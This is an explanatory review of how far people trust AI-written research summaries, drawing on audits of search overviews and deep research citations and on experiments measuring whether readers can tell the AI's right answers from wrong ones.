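# Human trust in AI-generated research, and whether users learn to discount its errors

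## What it means for trust to match reliability

An AI research summary is an AI-written account of what other sources say. The shortest kind is the overview that a search engine shows above its results. A chatbot such as ChatGPT gives a longer answer, often with links to web pages. Literature-review tools collect academic papers on a question and summarise their findings. Deep research systems search many sources by themselves and write a long report with citations. In each case, the text comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text.

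*AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI overviews in search and about half use chatbots. WashU (2026) describes an audit of Google's overviews in which about 11% of the checkable claims lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them. Anyone who reads these overviews for months will encounter wrong claims and will probably notice a few. Do such readers end up trusting the overviews about as much as they should, and do they learn to discount the errors? Both questions are hard to pin down because "trust" and "discount" each have more than one meaning.

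### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person believes about how reliable a system is, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, such as adopting, editing, acting on or ignoring it. The two don't always match. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports on a YouGov survey which found that 28% of US online searchers trust information from an AI assistant, yet 48% use AI-assisted search. Part of that gap is probably harmless, because a person can want a second opinion without trusting it much. Among people who search with AI assistants, only 16% start there, and 32% turn to the assistant after trying other sources.

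It is just as hard to tell whether users trust an answer when they don't check it. Lieb (2025) found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than users who saw none. Some of them may have trusted the summary, but others may have been in a hurry or had a question too trivial to check.

The distinction comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). Their cases include people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground, whereas operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and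 reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system and the operator's self-confidence also affect it. They also distinguish between calibration (whether trust corresponds to what the automation can do), resolution (how finely trust follows differences in capability) and specificity (whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole).

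### The formulas, and 100 claims

Suppose a summary makes N claims, of which R are right and W are wrong. A reader accepts r of the right claims and w of the wrong ones.

- **Calibration** is the match between acceptance, (r + w) / N, and accuracy, R / N.
- **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong claims that the reader accepts, w / W.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of right claims that the reader rejects, (R − r) / R.
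- **Discrimination** is the difference between the two acceptance rates, r / R − w / W. It equals 1 minus over-reliance minus under-reliance.

Some studies have readers rate their confidence in each claim instead of answering yes or no. Average confidence then replaces the acceptance rate, and a common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who cannot tell right claims from wrong ones scores 50%.

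Suppose a system makes 100 claims, 90 of them right, and a reader accepts 85 of the right claims and 8 of the wrong ones. Acceptance is 93% and accuracy is 90%, so on average the reader's trust closely matches the system's reliability. Under-reliance, the share of right claims rejected, is only 5.6%, but over-reliance, the share of wrong claims accepted, is 80%. The high over-reliance has little effect on the average because only ten claims are wrong. Calibration of this kind is a weak requirement. A reader who accepted 90 of the 100 claims at random would have a calibration gap of zero and would, on average, accept nine of the ten errors.

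Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, found a similar pattern in an experiment that asked 432 undergraduates in computing courses to predict the output of 14 short Python programs. A chatbot gave a scripted recommendation with reasoning for each problem, and six of the 14 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The students accepted 86.03% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2.37% of the correct ones. Their overall acceptance rate was therefore about 93%, the same as in the example above, but only 57% of the advice was right, so they were badly calibrated as well as bad at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The 86% figure is not an estimate for research summaries, because predicting what code will print is a different task from reading a report, and the error rate was about four times the one in the Google audit.

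### Uniform and selective discounting

Suppose the reader of the 100 claims finds out that one in ten is wrong. The reader could respond with uniform discounting, which means trusting every claim less. A reader who accepts 70% of the claims, whatever their quality, keeps 63 right ones and 7 wrong ones. The reader could instead use selective discounting, which means trusting less only those claims that are more likely to be wrong. A reader who is good at this might accept 85 right claims and 3 wrong ones.

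| | Right claims accepted (of 90) | Wrong claims accepted (of 10) | Acceptance | Over-reliance | Discrimination | Wrong share of what the reader believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 85 | 8 | 93% | 80% | 14 points | 8.6% |
| Uniform discounter | 63 | 7 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 10% |
| Selective discounter | 85 | 3 | 88% | 30% | 64 points | 3.4% |

Compared with the trusting reader, the uniform discounter gives up 22 right claims to avoid a single error, and one in ten of the remaining beliefs is still false. If a reader accepts the same fraction q of the R right claims and the W wrong ones, the wrong share of the accepted claims is qW / (qR + qW). The q cancels, leaving W / N, which is the error rate of the summary itself. General scepticism therefore lowers the number of false beliefs only by reducing how many claims the reader accepts.

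Uniform discounting discards nine correct claims for every error it removes, so it is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. In that case, the reader would do better to ignore the summary altogether. Discounting by checking claims has a different result. A reader who looks up 30 claims at random will find about three errors on average and can keep the other 27 claims, but has to do the work of checking all 30.

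"Learning to discount" can mean discounting uniformly or selectively, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A survey that finds falling trust in AI may show only uniform discounting. The same is true of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Calibration figures do not help much either. The trusting reader's acceptance rate is three points from the true accuracy and the selective discounter's is two points from it, although the trusting reader accepted eight errors and the selective discounter accepted three.

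Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this separation a formal version. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer, given that the person's own answer was different. Then they compare three payoffs. The "best" payoff belongs to an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and always backs the one more likely to be right. The "matched" payoff belongs to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but chooses the most suitable cases. The "actual" payoff is what the real person earned. From these come two losses:

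reliance loss = (best − matched) / Δ

discrimination loss = (matched − actual) / Δ

Δ is the largest possible gain from combining the human's and the AI's answers, compared with whichever of the two performs better alone. Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, and a uniform change in trust does not reduce it.

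Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising participants to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference.

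Part of the discrimination loss is probably unavoidable, because the ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer to every question is to be right, which no real participant could know. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less demanding benchmark and reached the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that people have their own answer before they see the AI's. This is true of someone taking a test, but someone reading a summary on an unfamiliar subject often has no answer of their own and has to go by plausibility, wording and whatever sources the summary cites.

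The over-reliance formula grades a decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and contrasts it with strategy-graded reliance, where deferring to an AI is appropriate if the person could expect it to do better than they would. A reader who accepts a type of claim that the system gets right 99 times in 100 has acted sensibly, even if this particular claim is wrong. Some errors look exactly like correct claims until someone opens the source, so zero over-reliance is not a realistic target for people who read without checking sources.

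### Trust for the right reasons

Trust can also match reliability by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls trust "warranted" only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. The paper gives the example of a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who trusts a system for its interface will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, that user's trust would not change. The same condition applies to distrust. Someone who would doubt a flawless system as much as a faulty one has not learned anything from the faulty system's errors.

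Their test measures trust, changes how good the system really is, and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted. The test is good in principle, but if trust in research summaries didn't change, the result would be ambiguous. Readers might not care about accuracy, or they might have had no way to see that it had changed.

Jacovi and Miller also describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. A user who knows the pattern can trust this model on the cases it gets right. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness is about having access to whatever separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Users need this access to discount errors selectively, and whether they have it depends as much on what the system shows as on the users themselves.

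### What the usual measures capture

Trust ratings are easy to collect, and they capture an attitude that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. But a single rating of a whole system doesn't show whether users can tell its correct outputs from its wrong ones, and higher ratings may go with worse decisions. In the Python experiment, average trust was 5.01 on a 7-point scale, and students with higher trust made fewer appropriate decisions (a correlation of −0.42). Part of this reflects the design. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, so accepting everything led to many mistakes, and it would have led to far fewer with a system that is right 90% of the time. Jacovi and Miller argue, more fundamentally, that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where they lose nothing if it fails, does not measure trust.

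Two common adoption rates measure how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that both ignore whether the AI was right. Also, when people already held the AI's view, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Many experiments therefore collect people's answers before and after the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

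The choice of definition matters when comparing numbers across studies. If the person and the AI both start out wrong and the final answer is still wrong, the traditional definition counts this as over-reliance, while the before-and-after definition leaves it out. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each definition and two using a third scheme. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on novices, and they note that few researchers have looked at how reliance develops over time, which is the evidence needed to tell whether users learn. The two-step procedure also differs from ordinary reading, since hardly anyone writes down an answer before looking at a search overview.

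Asking people to bet money that an answer is right adds the risk that a rating lacks, and bets on individual claims can show directly whether people trust correct claims more than incorrect ones. But a cautious person stakes less than a bold one with the same belief, and being asked to bet is a hint that the answer may be wrong, so people may read more carefully than they normally would. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues more generally that behavioural measures are informative only if we know what incentives and information people had, and that we cannot infer calibration from use or acceptance alone.

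Counting advice only as accepted or rejected also misses partial influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Some chose a square next to the AI's recommendation, which a simple count would have recorded as a rejection. They did this selectively, depending on the quality of the advice, and this partial alignment improved their decisions.

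For written text, edit distance measures partial adoption by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements between the AI's draft and the version the person keeps. It doesn't show whether those edits changed the meaning. Adding the word "not" reverses a finding with only a few characters, while polishing a paragraph's style may change hundreds. Someone who checks every citation, finds no errors and changes nothing also gets the same score of zero as someone who never checked.

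## How often AI research summaries are wrong

A claim in an AI research summary can be false, and it can also lack support in the page cited for it. These problems often occur separately, because a summary can cite the wrong page for a true claim or accurately repeat a false claim from a bad source. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he finished first. A day later, Google's AI Overview put him at the top of a list of tech journalists with a reputation for competitive eating, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. A reader who checked the overview against Germain's post would have found that they agreed.

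How far users should trust a summary therefore depends on both its accuracy, or how often its claims are true, and its citation support, or how often the cited pages back those claims. Accuracy matters to anyone who will act on an answer, and citation support matters to anyone who wants to check it or pass the source on.

### Google's AI Overviews

The best-known figures come from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after the switch to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers not fully supported by their cited pages rose from 37% to 56%, according to the Miami Herald article.

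*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the original report, gives the last two figures, 37% and 56%, as shares of all overviews, not just the correct ones. As shares of the correct ones, they are about 42% and 60%. The report compares the two models on only 158 questions, but chance alone is still unlikely to produce a jump of that size. However, these are the questions for which Oumi could retrieve an overview and its sources in both rounds, and they may not be typical. In a larger Gemini 3 sample of 1,609 overviews, 91% were correct, but only 39% were correct and fully supported.

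"Fully supported" is a strict standard, because a single unsupported side remark fails an overview. The sources supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi compared the claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could have counted as unsupported.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three points of their SimpleQA scores. This addresses the wrong answers but not the choice of questions, so readers probably shouldn't take the 9% error rate as the rate for everyday searches. Critics also complained that AI systems did the grading. Oumi, which sells tools for building such graders, checked its graders by hand, but the check Webb describes for the support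 grader covered only 25 accurate overviews.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses searches closer to the ones people really make. It is the audit WashU described, which found 11% of claims unsupported or contradicted. The researchers entered searches that were trending on Google in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. These problems affected none of the claims in 42% of the overviews and more than half of the claims in 2.7% of them.

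The true rate may be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues could not read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages. But the rate could be higher for research questions, because about half of the searches were about sport, which is probably easier to summarise.

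An audit using harder questions found much less support for cited statements. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found 95% support on health, but from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the simpler questions in Xu's audit and the use of a different checking model may explain the gap.

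The study also found no relationship between how well sources supported an overview and how accurate it was (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for overviews with citations. This may be because the model writes an answer from what it learned in training and then attaches pages that seem to fit, though the study can't confirm this. Oumi's figures suggest a weak relationship on short factual questions, where sources supported about two thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. Even on these questions, a supported claim is not strong evidence that the answer is right.

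A user's experience of the overviews' accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the cited links support them, and vice versa. After the switch to Gemini 3, users who later found out whether the facts they had looked up were true had good reason to trust the overviews more, but those who opened the links had good reason to trust the links less.

### Deep research reports

Deep research systems read more sources and write far longer answers, so there is more to check. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and deep research systems on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

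DeepTRACE splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A tick in the citation grid means that the statement cites the source. A tick in the support grid means that the source backs the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. The main measures follow from these grids:

citation accuracy = ticks in both grids / ticks in the citation grid

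citation thoroughness = ticks in both grids / ticks in the support grid

unsupported statements = relevant statements with no tick in the support grid / all relevant statements

In the paper's example, an answer makes seven citations, and four point to a source that backs the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid has ten ticks, and the accurate citations cover four, so thoroughness is 4/10. One of the six relevant statements has no supporting source, so 17% are unsupported. The results for deep research systems in August 2025 were as follows.

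| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% | 80.1% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. Deep research answers were not always better supported than those from ordinary AI search. You.com and Perplexity left a far larger share of relevant statements unsupported in their deep research modes than in their search modes, where the share was between 23% and 47%.

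The most extreme figures warrant some caution. Perplexity's 97.5% is hard to reconcile with a citation accuracy of 58%, unless most of its accurate citations were for statements that the grader classed as irrelevant to the question. The grader was a language model, and its judgements of support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. The large differences between systems are more informative than any single number.

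Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026) built a research agent at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and ran it on 130 research questions with 14 language models from 2026. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. With the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts.

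These scores may be somewhat harsh. Onweller and colleagues applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no link of its own, including some that the link may not have been meant to support. Other methods give more favorable results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Even so, a reader of a long report should expect at least a noticeable minority of its citations to fail.

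When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (single actions such as a web search) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. Links remained just as likely to work and to be on topic. The researchers tested only two models this way, but the result is evidence against trusting a report more because it took more research.

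### How updates make experience out of date

Onweller and colleagues' results also show that citation support can change a lot between versions of a model, and not always for the better. The pass rate on the fact check fell from 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% with its successor, Opus 4.6, and from 58.8% with GPT-5.2 to 47.7% with GPT-5.4. It rose from 51.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% with Sonnet 4.6.

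A reader who had learned how far to trust Opus 4.5's citations would have trusted Opus 4.6's too much. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the reader would need to check about 70 citations from each version. Detecting the rise in the overviews' accuracy from 85% to 91% would take about 460 verified answers from each version, and few people verify hundreds of search answers in the four months that separated Oumi's two rounds. Personal experience alone is therefore unlikely to keep up with changes of this size, though none of these audits observed how users adjust to an update.

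Reliability can vary even when the model stays the same. According to the Times article, Google may give correct and incorrect answers to the same query seconds apart. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested deep research systems on revising their own reports and found that OpenAI's system lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations in revision. Someone who checks a first draft and then asks for changes has to check the new version as well.

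### Which errors a reader can notice

Readers can only learn from errors that they notice, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others.

Invented references are the easiest errors to catch, because a reader can click the link or search for the title in seconds without knowing the subject, although a dead link may also belong to a real page that has moved. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that commercial models and deep research systems fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. *BizSage* (2026) cites rates of 14% to 95% for language models working alone, but found far fewer invented references in systems that search the literature. Its own system, also called BizSage, produced none among 894 references in twenty literature surveys, while two competitors produced five and two in the same number of surveys. About 40% of the real references from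 one competitor, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. Readers can often spot these from the titles, but will miss them if they check only that the references exist.

To notice an unsupported citation, the reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. A working link to a relevant page may still not support the claim. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 47.7% of citations passed the fact check. The difference between the claim and the source can also be small. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to the cited page the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

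Opening every source doesn't always show whether a summary is right. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. Of its three sources, one gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. In deep research systems, errors may also arise in steps the reader never sees. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines three open-source systems in which several AI agents pass material to one another, often in condensed form, and both facts and citations can get corrupted in the process.

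The errors that readers catch are therefore a biased sample. Someone who judges a system by its dead links will think it has become reliable once they disappear, even if half of the working links don't support the text. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on deep research agents, argues that their most dangerous failures are increasingly plausible ones.

An overstated conclusion is even harder to notice, because the source exists and reports something close to the claim. Suppose a trial finds that a drug helped 60 patients with mild symptoms, and the summary says the drug works. To catch the error, a reader has to compare how broad and how certain the two statements are, and may need to read the paper's methods and limitations as well as its abstract.

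The audits provide little evidence of how common this is. Xu and colleagues labelled 4.4% of claims "vague", meaning that the sources supported them only in broader or less specific terms. One such claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., when one source gave that time for the previous year's ceremony and another gave only a typical length. They counted vague claims as consistent with the sources, so their 11% leaves out some claims that were more precise than the evidence. DeepTRACE measures overconfidence, which it found in 0% to 20% of deep research answers to debate questions, but its measure is based on an answer's tone and balance, not on whether the claims go further than the sources.

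To notice an omission, a reader has to know the subject already, read the sources in full or consult an independent account. In Agnoli and colleagues' health audit, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. The overviews earned 21.6% of the points for completeness, partly because they were short. They averaged 283 words, and the grading criteria were meant for somewhat longer chatbot answers. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission matters mainly when the missing point would have changed what the reader believed or did.

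Among the 2,065 overviews for which physicians' criteria named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, which a patient could follow without noticing anything wrong.

One-sided answers are omissions too, and the DeepTRACE table shows that deep research systems gave them to more than half of the debate questions. A reader can ask for the opposing case, but missing details are harder to ask for. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out details such as how long a patient had had symptoms. A student who had examined the patient could add these details, but someone with only the note might not realise they were missing.

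## Whether readers can tell wrong answers from right ones

Checking a source takes time, so people often judge an AI answer by its text alone. This works only if wrong answers read differently from right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether readers can tell the two apart. They compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with a measure of the model's own confidence, which the readers couldn't see.

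### The model's confidence and the reader's

An LLM produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities to measure models' confidence in their answers. For multiple-choice questions, they had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer with a letter, then rescaled the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1. The model's confidence was the rescaled probability of the letter it chose. For short-answer trivia questions, they had a small version of GPT-4o answer, then used a second prompt to ask whether that answer to the question was true or false. The model's confidence was the probability of "true", rescaled so that the probabilities of "true" and "false" added up to 1.

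In the first experiment, 122 native English speakers in the US each read 40 multiple-choice questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions at high-school to professional level. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

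calibration error = sum over bins of (share of estimates in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Calibration error is a stricter measure than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin can't cancel out underconfidence in another. Readers had a much higher calibration error than the models for both types of question. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy.

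Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of a right and a wrong answer, readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. For someone who simply accepts or rejects each claim, this score equals 50% plus half the discrimination, counting ties as half. The readers' scores therefore correspond to a discrimination of about 18 to 20 points, not much better than the trusting reader's 14 in the earlier example of 100 claims. The models' scores correspond to 49 to 56 points, closer to the selective discounter's 64.

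The overconfidence is partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. They selected questions across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone with an accurate idea of how these models do on ordinary questions could therefore have looked overconfident. The discrimination result is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on the share of right answers. But it comes from old models, and the text of newer ones may contain more or fewer clues about whether an answer is right.

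Participants seem to have done so badly because they knew too little to correct the model, and so had to judge its answers by how convincing the explanations were. After rating the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

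### Length and wording

A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the explanations. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. The median long explanation from GPT-3.5 was 115 words and the median short one was 34. Responses with no explanation were about nine words long.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Discrimination scores were 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare answers, and the data favoured no real difference. A deep research report is many times longer than these 115-word explanations. The experiment can't show whether the effect holds at that length, but if it does, a long report will seem more reliable than a short answer with the same error rate.

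The wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest for "not sure" answers and highest for "sure" ones. People therefore understood the phrases and took them seriously. But the researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence, so people believed "sure" even though it carried no information about that confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then used the same data to simulate explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the estimates where the phrase happened to match: "not sure" below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the upper one. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models. Calibration error was lower, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, than with the default explanations. The evidence for better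 discrimination was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but only moderate for PaLM 2.

No participant used a system with consistently honest wording. People who did might learn to take "not sure" more seriously, or they might stop noticing it. Still, the simulation shows that the default explanations left out information readers could have used, because the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well and its text mostly didn't.

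Even with matched wording, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because knowing that A is doubtful does not help much in choosing between B, C and D. Someone reading a research summary can leave out a doubtful claim or look it up, so matched wording may help them more than it helped the people in this experiment.

### Experts judging abstracts

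Readers who know the field might do better. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues recruited 69 people with machine-learning expertise, over 80% of whom had a doctorate or were working on one. The study used abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release, each in three versions: the original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model), and a new abstract that the same model wrote from the full paper.

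About half of the participants had to guess which version they were reading. They made 98 guesses.

| True version | Guessed human | Guessed human, edited by AI | Guessed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Human, edited by AI | 11 | 18 | 4 |
| AI | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Readers correctly identified who wrote an abstract 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They judged 30 of the 33 AI-written abstracts to be at least partly written by a human, and were moderately confident in their guesses. The clues they relied on were often misleading. One reader thought an AI-written abstract was the work of "a well educated researcher", and another took the lack of results in a human-written abstract as a sign of AI.

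Some participants were told whether the abstract they read was written by AI or by a human, and the others were not. Average trust in the AI-written abstracts was about the same in both groups, at 0.54 with a label and 0.51 without one, on a scale from −2 to 2. Trust in the human-written abstracts was higher with a label (0.78) than without one (0.38). So these readers didn't trust text less when they knew AI had written it, but they did seem to trust it somewhat more when they knew a human had.

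This experiment tested whether experts could tell which abstracts were AI-written, not whether they could find errors. Nobody planted mistakes in the abstracts, and the readers did not have the papers to check them against. The results are still relevant to uniform discounting, because readers can trust AI-written abstracts less only if they can identify them. But knowing that an abstract was AI-written would not have shown readers which sentences, if any, were wrong.

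Akpinar and colleagues also cite a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that LLM summaries of scientific texts tend to exaggerate claims and generalise too far. A machine-learning researcher might suspect overgeneralisation when an abstract claims that a method works on all kinds of data, but they would have to check which data the paper used to be sure.

### Errors that people could have caught

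In some experiments, participants could have caught the error without opening a source. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but simple arithmetic shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

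In Shaw and Nave's main experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden prompts made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. Those with access opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 13 percentage points. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

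The 80% figure probably makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. People working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have failed anyway. People may also have opened the chat mostly when they were stuck. Accuracy across all puzzles, including those where the chat went unopened, is a better measure of the harm. It fell to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong and rose to 71.0% when it was right. On average, people with the chatbot did slightly better than people working alone (51% compared with 46%), even though half of its answers were wrong.

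Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by more than their accuracy. People with access put their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. People who rated their general trust in AI higher used the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

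A later online experiment with 450 people shows that this behaviour can change. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They discounted advice selectively, following 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 80% in the control group, and 92% of the right ones, compared with 88%. Their discrimination, the gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers, was about 35 points instead of 8.

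The chatbot's errors were random, so the feedback couldn't show participants which puzzles it would get wrong. More likely, they did more of the work themselves, either for the money or because they had learned that the chatbot was often wrong. The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. Wrong advice still hurt these participants' performance. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot.

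In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people another way to avoid errors, by letting them decline any question. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got those details wrong almost every time.

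When they weren't paid for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined 1% to 6%. People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right (9.2% compared with 27.5%), so some of them must have given the AI's wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. Part of this gap may come from people who declined to answer and then reported low confidence, but even if all of them had reported zero, the average for the other answers without AI would have been only about 36.

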